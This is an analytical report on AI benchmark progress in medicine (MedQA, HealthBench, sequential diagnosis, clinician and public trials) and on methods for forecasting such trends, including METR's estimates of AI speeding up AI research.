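Medicine has a longer record than law. Researchers have used one set of medical exam questions since 2020, and in that time models have gone from failing it to scoring close to the maximum. Newer tests cover health conversations and diagnosis in stages. Several trials have also measured what happens when doctors and members of the public use these models, and their results are much less impressive than the test scores.

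### MedQA

MedQA's multiple-choice questions mostly describe a patient and ask what is wrong or what to do. One concerns a 27-year-old woman with chronic bronchitis, an infertile brother and a genetic disease that affects a chloride transporter. The model has to recognise cystic fibrosis, know that it can cause a lack of certain vitamins, and pick the matching option, slow blood clotting.

When Di Jin and colleagues published the test in September 2020, their best system answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly. In December 2022, Google researchers reported 67.6% for Flan-PaLM, the model on which they built Med-PaLM. That was about 17 points above the previous best and above the roughly 60% a student needs to pass the real exam. Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in May 2023, a gain of 19 points in less than five months. GPT-4 with specialised prompts scored 90.2% that November, and Med-Gemini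 scored 91.1% in April 2024.

Those scores came from different teams that prompted their models differently. The scores on Vals AI's *MedQA* page are easier to compare because they come from a single tester. GPT-3.5 scored 58.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 82.0%, and o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, 96.5%. From GPT-3.5 to o1, the best score rose by about 21 points a year and the error rate fell by about 75% a year. The odds of a correct answer grew roughly fivefold each year, compared with 45% a year in Mertens and colleagues' survey of written work. A forecast that started with GPT-3.5's score in early 2023 and added 10% a year would have put the best score at about 69% when o1 came out.

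The top score then did not rise for 16 months. No later model had beaten o1 by April 2026, when Vals AI archived the test because almost all new models scored above 95%. GPT-5.1 came closest, about three questions behind on a set of 2,000.

The models may still have been getting better at medicine. Physicians have found faults in about 7% of MedQA's questions, so the last few points depend partly on matching a flawed answer key. The price of a given score also kept falling. The best score did not improve in the eight months between the releases of o1 and GPT-5 Mini, but GPT-5 Mini nearly matched it with 96.1%. It did so at a sixtieth of o1's price for the text it reads and a thirtieth for the text it writes.

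### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test models on questions closer to those patients and doctors ask. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations and 48,000 grading criteria. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that the criteria include whether a reply contains the necessary facts and avoids technical jargon.

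Scores on HealthBench rose quickly at first. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o, 41.8% for o1 and 59.8% for o3. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, the same models scored 0.0%, 7.9% and 31.6%. GPT-5 reached 46.2% on the hard subset in August 2025, a year after the version of GPT-4o that scored zero. This is one of the largest yearly gains in either profession in percentage points, though part of it is probably because the subset was selected from conversations that earlier models handled badly.

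Scores have stalled since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 57.7% on HealthBench and 34.7% on the hard subset, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released more than ten months later, scored 57.0% and 33.1%.

OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, above which differences in score reflect the grading more than the answers. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, because it created the test and its new model has not improved on it. The explanation is still plausible, because physicians disagree on more than a fifth of the grading decisions. It is less convincing for the hard subset, where the best models still miss two thirds of the available points.

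### How the length of an answer changes the trend

These scores include a correction for length. On HealthBench, the formula is:

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (average length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

GPT-5.1 had a raw score of 64.2%, which the formula reduces to 50.9% because its replies averaged 4,222 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol had a raw score of 55.6%, but its replies averaged 1,764 characters, so the formula raises its score to 57.0%. From the first model to the second, the raw score fell by almost 9 points and the adjusted score rose by 6. The adjusted comparison is fairer only if the roughly 2,500 extra characters in GPT-5.1's replies were padding rather than help for the patient.

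Comparing scores from different announcements is even riskier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, reports a HealthBench score of 62.6% for GPT-5.4. The June card reports a raw score of 55.7% for the same model. Its average reply had shrunk from 3,311 to 2,275 characters, and OpenAI says the older models in its comparisons are recent versions that may differ slightly from those it first tested. Comparing GPT-5.4's March score with GPT-5.6 Sol's June score would suggest a drop of 7 points, but the two models' June scores are almost the same.

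### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, tests models on conversations with clinicians instead of the public. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system for answering clinicians' questions, reports that OpenAI selected the 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations. The tasks include advice on a patient's care, medical research and paperwork. OpenAI made the test hard on purpose. About a third of the tasks come from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

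The adjusted score rose from 46.2% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, or about 16 points a year. Most of that gain came after March 2026. GPT-5.1 scored 39.6%, below GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1% in March, 1.9 points more than GPT-5 seven months earlier. The score then rose by 12.4 points in less than four months. A forecaster in March would have estimated about 3 points a year, a fifth of the rate measured through June.

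OpenAI built the test and sells the models, so its developers may have concentrated on this kind of question. The company says its other internal health tests show similarly large gains. In its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported a score of 63.4% for the model. It later corrected the model's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the evaluation, according to the change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also tested Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%.

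Doctors who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and access to the web, scored 43.7%. The format favored the models, because doctors, unlike chatbots, rarely write long replies to typed questions, and a rubric gives credit for completeness. But doctors picked many of the tasks because models had trouble with them, which should have lowered the models' scores more than the doctors'.

The software around GPT-5.4 raised its score by 11 points, which equals about eight months of improvement at the yearly rate above. The model scored 48.1% on its own and 59.0% inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that includes a search of medical literature.

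### Other medical tasks

Mercor's APEX-1 covers medicine, investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Its best score is 75.6%, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. When Mercor launched the test in autumn 2025, GPT-5 led with 64.2%. This 11-point rise in about a year doesn't establish a rate of "10 points a year" in medicine, because Mercor has since expanded the set of tasks and the score is an average over the four professions. If the other three had each gained 15 points, the average would have risen by about 11 points with no improvement in medicine. GDPval's average over 44 occupations has the same limitation.

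Tests of clerical work are too new to show a trend. Plushcap's *February 2026 Summaries* (2026) describes two such tests from Vals AI, both using patient records with the names removed. On MedScribe, which tests whether a model can turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a medical note, GPT-5.1 scored 88%. On MedCode, which has 2,755 examples of assigning the standard codes for diagnoses, leading models scored around 50%. A clinic could therefore find the same model useful for notes but unreliable for diagnosis codes.

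PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed*, is closer to a doctor's daily work. An agent looks up information in a simulated records system, takes the necessary actions and documents them. The test's 100 cases cover 21 specialties and include 670 checkpoints. A program verifies some of these checkpoints by inspecting the records afterwards.

### Diagnosis in steps

In a clinic, doctors have to find the relevant facts that an exam question would give them. Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tested how well models do this in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model starts with two or three sentences about a patient. It can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, and each test adds to the total cost.

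A second AI model, which has the full case, reveals a finding only when the first model requests it. When the published case doesn't include a test result, the second model generates one consistent with the rest of the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

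GPT-4o reached the right diagnosis in 49.3% of cases and o3 in 78.6%. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, a gain of 29 percentage points in eleven months under identical conditions. But o3 also spent $7,850 per case on tests, compared with $2,745 for GPT-4o, so some of the improvement came from more testing.

Nori and colleagues then had o3 play a panel of five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading theory and one who objects to wasteful tests. Accuracy rose only slightly, to 79.9%, but the cost of tests fell to about $2,400 per case. This cut the cost per correct diagnosis from about $10,000 to $3,000 with the same model. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong after $3,431 of tests. The panel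 asked the patient about hand sanitiser and got it right for $795. With several panels working in parallel, accuracy reached 85.5%, at $7,184 per case.

Microsoft also had 21 doctors from the United States and Britain attempt the 56 most recent cases. They averaged 19.9% and the best scored 41%, so the AI appears to be four times as accurate as a doctor.

That comparison is weak evidence about ordinary medicine. All 21 doctors were generalists, and the journal picks cases that are unusually difficult and instructive. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues also barred the doctors from using search engines and other online sources, to keep them from finding the published answers. The researchers acknowledge these limits and ask whether a whole hospital team would be a fairer comparison.

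AI's lead over doctors is much smaller on easier cases. Google tested its AMIE system in 159 simulated consultations with actors as patients. AMIE put the right diagnosis first in 78% of them and primary care doctors in 66%, a lead of 12 points, compared with more than 60 on the harder cases.

The Microsoft cases also include no healthy patients, so the study cannot show how often the AI would find a disease that isn't there. Suppose one in 1,000 people who see their doctor about a headache has a brain tumour. A system that catches the tumour but also wrongly suspects a tumour in 5% of the others would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of sick patients. In practice, it would send about 50 of every 1,000 patients for scans even though they had no tumour.

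### The yearly rates

The table shows the series for which both scores come from the same test. For HealthBench, the "error rate" is the share of available points the model missed. Most periods are shorter than a year, so their yearly figures are extrapolations.

| Test and models | Period | First score | Last score | Points per year | Yearly fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, best published result | September 2020 to December 2022 | 36.7% | 67.6% | 14 | 26% |
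| MedQA, GPT-3.5 to o1 | Early 2023 to December 2024 | 58.5% | 96.5% | 21 | 75% |
| MedQA, best score after o1 | December 2024 to April 2026 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0 | 0% |
| HealthBench, GPT-4o to o3 | August 2024 to April 2025 | 32.0% | 59.8% | 40 | 53% |
| HealthBench, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2025 to June 2026 | 57.7% | 57.0% | −1 | None |
| HealthBench Hard, GPT-4o to GPT-5 | August 2024 to August 2025 | 0.0% | 46.2% | 46 | 46% |
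| HealthBench Hard, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2025 to June 2026 | 34.7% | 33.1% | −2 | None |
| HealthBench Professional, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2025 to June 2026 | 46.2% | 60.5% | 16 | 29% |
| Sequential diagnosis, GPT-4o to o3 | May 2024 to April 2025 | 49.3% | 78.6% | 32 | 61% |

In every row, the error rate either fell by at least 25 percent a year or did not fall at all. No row shows an improvement of about 10 percent a year in any unit.

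Over a longer period, the average gain on MedQA does come close to 10 points a year. The best score rose from 36.7% in September 2020 to 96.5% in April 2026, or 10.8 percentage points a year. But it rose much faster than that until the end of 2024 and not at all afterwards, so the average describes neither period well. The average also falls with each month that brings no higher score, and would be about 9.5 points by the end of 2026 if the record still stood. In relative terms, the score grew 19 percent a year, so MedQA does not support a compound growth rate of 10 percent, whereas LegalBench roughly does.

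### Doctors with and without a model

A hospital that buys one of these models usually gives it to doctors, so it needs to know how much the model improves their work. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 American doctors worked through written cases. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, compared with 74% for the others. The margin of error for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points, so the true effect could easily have been zero. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

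In a second trial, published in 2025, Goh and other colleagues tested 92 doctors on decisions about how to treat and manage patients. Those given GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than the rest but took about two minutes longer per case. This time, GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it.

Both trials used GPT-4, so a better model cannot explain the larger benefit in the second. The tasks were different, and doctors may find it easier to accept advice on a treatment plan than to abandon a diagnosis they have settled on. A plot of the two results by year of publication would still show the benefit of AI more than tripling.

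### Members of the public

The gap was much wider in a trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from treatment at home to an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

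When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time by themselves, while participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. Participants often left out important symptoms, and when a model suggested several possible conditions, they did not reliably pick the right one.

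### Clinics in Kenya

The best-known deployment is at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Together with OpenAI, Penda studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in 2025. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found. The clinician could change the plan or ignore the warning.

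Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. These are differences between two groups at one time, not yearly rates. Part of the difference could come from fuller notes, because the reviewers worked from written records. How well patients said they had recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups, but most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit would be hard to detect.

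AI Consult gave warnings without being asked, which may be why it helped where a chatbot often does not. Penda also trained its staff and encouraged them to respond to the warnings, and clinicians with the tool learned to leave fewer serious warnings unresolved. Their work could therefore improve over several months while the model stayed the same.

### From a better model to better care

These studies make it hard to forecast results in a clinic from a benchmark trend. In Bean's trial, people using the models succeeded about 36% as often as the models did alone. If that ratio stayed the same, a perfect model would raise the users' success rate from 34.5% to about 36%. In Goh's first trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors without it, but giving it to doctors raised their scores by only 2 points, an eighth of the difference. At that ratio, a new model that scored 8 points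 higher than GPT-4 would raise those doctors' scores by only 1 more point.

Either share could change. A model that asked about missing symptoms could help the public far more, even if its score on complete descriptions stayed the same. If a hospital let a model handle some cases alone, the doctor's willingness to take advice would matter less. Care could therefore improve faster or more slowly than benchmark scores.

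Broader evidence also suggests that exam scores are a rough guide to clinical performance. Kim and Yoon (2025) collected 702 evaluations of AI on clinical work from 168 studies and compared them with the models' scores on medical question sets. The rank correlation was 0.59, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the models identically. Higher-scoring models usually did better at clinical work, but with many exceptions.

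OpenAI's own tests hint that doctors' contribution may be changing. According to The Decoder, doctors' edits could improve the HealthBench answers of models from September 2024. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the doctors did. If this also holds in practice, a doctor who checks every reply could start to lower the average quality of the replies while still catching an occasional dangerous one.

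The trials by Goh and Bean and the Penda study all used models released by 2024, so they can't show how much doctors or patients would gain from the models of 2026. Doctors have adopted AI without waiting for trials of the newer models. In an American Medical Association survey cited by The Decoder, 72% of US doctors said they used AI in their clinical practice in 2026, up from 48% a year earlier.

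### Rare and dangerous errors

An average score can hide a large fall in serious errors. When GPT-5 replaced o3, the score on HealthBench Hard rose by 15 points, but OpenAI reports that failures to warn properly in potentially urgent situations fell more than eightfold. A patient with chest pain would have benefited far more from the new model than the 15-point rise suggests.

An average score can also rise while a dangerous habit gets worse. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that several doctors have agreed on, GPT-5.2 scored 94.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 96.6%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for missing information much less often, and lists this as one of the model's main weaknesses. If a patient forgets to mention that she takes a blood thinner, a model that doesn't ask about her medicines could recommend a painkiller that makes her bleed.

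High exam scores don't rule out such failures either. Vals AI added racial stereotypes to MedQA questions without changing the correct answers. The results of o1, the top-scoring model, changed significantly for all five racial groups tested. Some models used the stereotypes to justify wrong answers, for example by attributing a Black patient's fatigue to her supposed eating habits.

Safety tests need to be very large to measure rare errors. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. The other 0.4% comes to about 28 conversations, and the percentage doesn't distinguish trivial errors from potentially fatal ones. At the same rate, a hospital system with a million such conversations a year would have 4,000 unsafe or inaccurate responses.

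Even a perfect result on a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a model makes no dangerous errors in *n* independent cases, its true error rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For the 525 tasks in HealthBench Professional, that limit is one dangerous error in 175. Testers would need about 30,000 cases without a dangerous error to show that the rate is below one in 10,000, and millions to show that it had then fallen by 10 percent in a year.

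## How far a trend can be projected

The available AI scores on legal and medical tasks end in 2026, but some of the decisions that depend on them will have effects well into the 2030s. A law firm that cuts its trainee intake now will have fewer experienced lawyers in ten years, and a hospital that trains a radiologist expects to employ her for decades. Both have to project AI's future performance from past scores.

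### Three curves through the same scores

To project a trend, a forecaster first chooses a unit, such as the score or the odds of success, and then a curve, which is an assumption about how that unit changes over time. The forecaster fits the curve by adjusting its numbers until it passes as close as possible to the past results, then works out how much the projection would change if those results were slightly off, and reports a range.

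Suppose the best score on a legal test was 20% two years ago, 30% last year and 42% this year, and a firm wants to predict the score three years from now. A forecaster can draw a curve through the first and last scores and check it against the middle one.

An exponential curve grows by the same percentage every year. The score grew 2.1-fold in two years, or 45% a year. Three more years at that rate would bring it to 128%, above the maximum possible score of 100%.

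To fit a logistic curve, the forecaster picks a ceiling, divides each score by its distance from that ceiling, and assumes that this ratio grows by the same percentage every year. With a ceiling of 100%, a rise in the score from 20% to 42% over two years takes the ratio from 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 to 42 ÷ 58 = 0.72, so it multiplies by 1.7 each year. After three more years at that rate, the ratio is 3.57, a score of 78%. With a ceiling of 60%, the ratio goes from 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5 to 42 ÷ 18 = 2.33, so it multiplies by 2.16 each year. After three more years, it is 23.5, a score of 58%.

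| | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago (actual score 20%) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Last year (actual score 30%) | 29.0% | 29.8% | 31.2% |
| This year (actual score 42%) | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Next year | 61% | 55% | 50% |
| In two years | 88% | 68% | 55% |
| In three years | 128% | 78% | 58% |

The middle score is too imprecise to distinguish between the two logistic curves. They were only 1.3 points apart last year, and on a test with 500 tasks, chance alone can move a score of 30% by 4 points in either direction. The test would need about 4,700 tasks to reduce that margin to 1.3 points, and the first and last scores would still be uncertain. Next year's result might not distinguish the curves either, because they will be only 5 points apart. A firm that needs a score of 75% therefore could not tell whether AI will reach it within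 three years or never.

Uncertainty in this year's score carries over into the forecast. If the true score is 38% or 46% instead of 42%, the curve with a ceiling of 100% gives 70% or 84% in three years. A forecast of "70% to 84%" would be statistically correct but would omit the larger uncertainty about where the ceiling lies. The ceiling could come from a faulty answer key or from a limit in the models themselves, and the three scores contain no information about either.

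### Exponential curves on percentage scores

Some published forecasts use curves that pass 100%. In *The Shape of the Thing*, Mollick drew exponential curves through the scores on four benchmarks, and *Large language models are not improving exponentially* extends them. His curve for GDPval, the test that compares models with professionals, stood at 87% on 5 March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April. His curve for Pencil Puzzle Bench, a set of logic puzzles, would also have passed 100% in April.

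The GDPval curve fitted its five results very closely, but many kinds of rising curve can pass close to five points. On the puzzles, the best model, GPT-5.4, cost $8.08 per attempt, compared with $0.28 for GPT-5.1, so part of the rise probably came from spending more on each puzzle. That part can continue only as long as someone is willing to keep paying more.

Mollick conceded in a post on X that "technically" he meant logistic improvement. His critic goes too far in the other direction by concluding that the scores show AI progress slowing down. The evidence for a slowdown includes the GDPval score's rise of only 12 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, less than in earlier steps. But that rise, from 71% to 83%, doubles the odds of matching or beating the professional, from 2.4 to 4.9, and it took about three months.

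### The S-curve forecast of February 2026

Time horizons have no maximum, so the objection about passing 100% doesn't apply to METR's chart. But Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-curve also fits it. They took the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and looked for the inflection point, where a logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling and its growth in absolute terms starts to slow. METR had reported that such a curve put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

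The same data can give such different answers partly because the two groups measured the error of a curve differently. METR works with the logarithm of the horizon, so each doubling counts equally, whether from two seconds to four or from two hours to four. Ge and colleagues fitted this curve to the horizon itself, so the few newest models have the most influence on the fit. If a curve gives an early model a horizon of one minute instead of two seconds, it is off by a factor of 30 on METR's scale but by less than a minute on Ge and colleagues' scale.

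Their main forecast comes from a second model, which splits progress into two parts. Leaving out scaling constants, it is:

time horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

Base ability comes mostly from larger models and more data. Reasoning ability comes from the training that turns a model into a reasoning model, and is zero for models without that training. Each ability follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues estimate that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning ability would do so in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is a new breakthrough.

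Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative, not a firm prediction. They tested their curves on the same results they used to fit them, and their two-part model has more adjustable parameters than METR's, which makes a close fit easier.

FAI's reply, *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), says that the models OpenAI and Anthropic released on the day the two-part forecast appeared "effectively" debunked it. That claim is too strong, because the forecast matched METR's trend until July, so no model released in February could have refuted it by staying on that trend.

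The single S-curve failed within months. It reached half its ceiling in June 2025, and GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3 hours that August, so the ceiling cannot have been much above 6 hours. By April 2026 the best model had reached about 17 hours, which also exceeded the exponential trend that Ge and colleagues were criticising. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 3 hours gives only about 9 hours by July 2026.

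The plateau in the two-part forecast had not appeared by November either, at least on tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR still found exponential improvement on those tasks. So far the forecast has been too low, though four months is a short time to test a forecast that gave no date for the plateau.

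A more general reply is that a series of S-curves can combine to produce steady growth. Suppose two techniques each raise the time horizon by 50% a year. Their effects multiply, so the horizon grows by 125% a year. When the first technique levels off, growth falls to 50%, but if a third starts raising the horizon by 50% a year at that moment, the chart hardly changes. Ge and colleagues accept this. They prove that the product of a fixed number of S-curves must eventually flatten, and they read METR's forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming. Reasoning models were one such breakthrough, but nobody can tell from the shape of the curve whether there will be another.

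### How well past forecasts turned out

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores for each of the next four summers on several benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems). For the summer of 2022, they predicted 12.7% on MATH, but the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57%, and the best score was about 68%. Steinhardt (2022) concluded in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress on MATH had been "much faster than predicted".

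A curve fitted to the earlier MATH scores would have been no more accurate. The best score was about 7% when the test came out in early 2021, and it stayed there until Google's Minerva model raised it to 50% in the summer of 2022.

Some forecasters did better in the next round. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several groups' predictions with the results for June 2023, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Both results fell well within the ranges that Steinhardt and the forecasting site Metaculus had given a year earlier. The Hypermind group's forecast for MMLU was again far too low.

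Steinhardt also examined a tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, whose participants included "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. In their first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, but a model exceeded that score in 2023. They raised their forecasts after Minerva, but AI specialists in the same tournament seem to have done better. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI progress tournament* reports that forecasters in another contest, with prize money, also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

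More recent one-year forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted the values several measures would reach by the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
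| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The four benchmark forecasts missed by an average of 10 points, about as much as AI gained in a year in Mertens and colleagues' survey of written work. A miss of that size matters less on these benchmarks because some scores rose by nearly 50 points during the year. But a forecaster who was equally inaccurate about legal memos could not tell a normal year from one with no progress.

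Across these contests, forecasts were too low more often than too high. The 2025 group's forecasts were far too low on cybersecurity and revenue, even though half of its members expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The group was, however, too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified.

There seems to be no resolved forecast for a dedicated legal or clinical test. Forecasters predicted MMLU's overall score but not its results in law or medicine. The nearest medical example in the 2025 survey is a question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and chemical weapons from "medium" to "high". Forecasters gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often, so this is weak evidence that the forecasters were wrong. The outcome also depended on a company's decision, not only on a model's knowledge of biology.

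Projecting older scores forward and comparing the results with later scores gives a partial test. On LegalBench, the odds of a correct answer grew by 45% in the year to November 2025. Another eleven months at that rate would have raised the best score to 90.4%, but it reached only 88.6%. On MedQA, the odds grew about fivefold a year until December 2024. Sixteen more months at that rate would have raised the best score to 99.6%, but it stayed at 96.5%.

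Both projections were too high, whereas such forecasts are usually too low. The forecasting contests mostly used tests with plenty of room for improvement, while these two tests were nearly saturated. On HealthBench Professional, which still had room for improvement, a projection made in March 2026 would have been far too low by June.

### When the causes of progress change

Anyone who extends these curves assumes that whatever produced past progress will continue at a similar pace. Computing power is the easiest cause to check. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, argues that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year because developers were rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large part of the budget.

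If reinforcement learning uses 2% of a company's computing power, the company can increase that amount 25-fold by raising the share to 50%, without buying more chips. After that, it can at most double the amount before it needs a larger budget. This limit is the reason for the forecast slowdown. No slowdown had appeared by METR's November update, but the forecast has another year to run.

Training data written by experts could change the pace of improvement in law and medicine in particular. Ge and colleagues attribute part of the recent progress in reasoning to data made for that purpose. A developer could commission the same kind of material from lawyers. If a lawyer charging $200 an hour took five hours to write one realistic assignment with a detailed rubric, ten thousand assignments would cost $10 million, which a company with billions in revenue can easily afford.

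Legal scores could then rise much faster than their past trend suggests, and slow down again once the data covered the common kinds of work. Rubrics would help less where, as Newsroom America puts it, success is "ill-defined or slow to confirm". An outside firm might see only the jump in scores and mistake the effect of a one-off purchase for a lasting change in the rate of progress.

### AI's part in its own development

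The third cause is AI's growing role in AI research, and the most detailed evidence on it comes from one company, Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data on the company's models, including unreleased ones, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR estimates that AI progress is now roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Employees still direct that research and use the models mainly as assistants.

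METR's estimate depends heavily on its choice of models and methods. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Infobae, METR's main figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had recently published because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. METR also acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

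Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is "hard to say exactly how much".

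A doubling is still more than some specialists expected. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Whether the faster pace can last depends on how hard the next improvements are to find. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the pace at which methods improve takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

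Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human staff grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers must now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. In informal polls, employees put the figure at about twelve times, but METR considers those polls very weak evidence, so they add little support to the estimate.

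Progress could accelerate further if better models keep supplying the extra work, but it will slow if they supply too little. Cotra says that if they keep supplying it, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

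Neither outcome can be used directly to forecast progress in law or medicine, because most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. In roughly the same year that METR found this acceleration, the best score on LegalBench rose by less than 2 points, while the best score on Harvey's test of whole legal assignments more than tripled in five months.

### One year ahead and five years ahead

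The table shows the effect of different rates of improvement for a professional test on which the best model now scores 50%. The middle estimate assumes that the odds of success grow by 45% a year, the rate Mertens and colleagues found for written work.

| What happens to progress | Score after one year | Score after five years |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 50% | 50% |
| It continues at half the recent pace | 55% | 72% |
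| It continues at the recent pace | 59% | 87% |
| It continues at twice the recent pace | 68% | 98% |

"Half" and "twice" refer to growth in the logarithm of the odds, so at twice the pace the odds themselves grow by 110% a year. All four rows assume that the test has no faulty questions, which would hold the score down.

After one year, the scores projected at the slowest and fastest rates are 18 points apart. Even at the fastest rate, the model still fails about a third of the tasks, so a firm can safely plan to have a lawyer check every memo. It can also decide how long a supplier contract to sign and how much checking to budget for. Next year's score will show whether the estimate was accurate, provided the testers keep the tasks and grading the same.

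After five years, the model fails half of the tasks in the first case and about one in forty in the last. At half the recent pace, it still fails 28% of them, and a firm would need almost as many reviewers as before. At twice the pace, the firm might need reviewers only for unusual cases. Projections to 2029 or 2030, such as those from MIT, give a much narrower range because they assume the recent trend continues.

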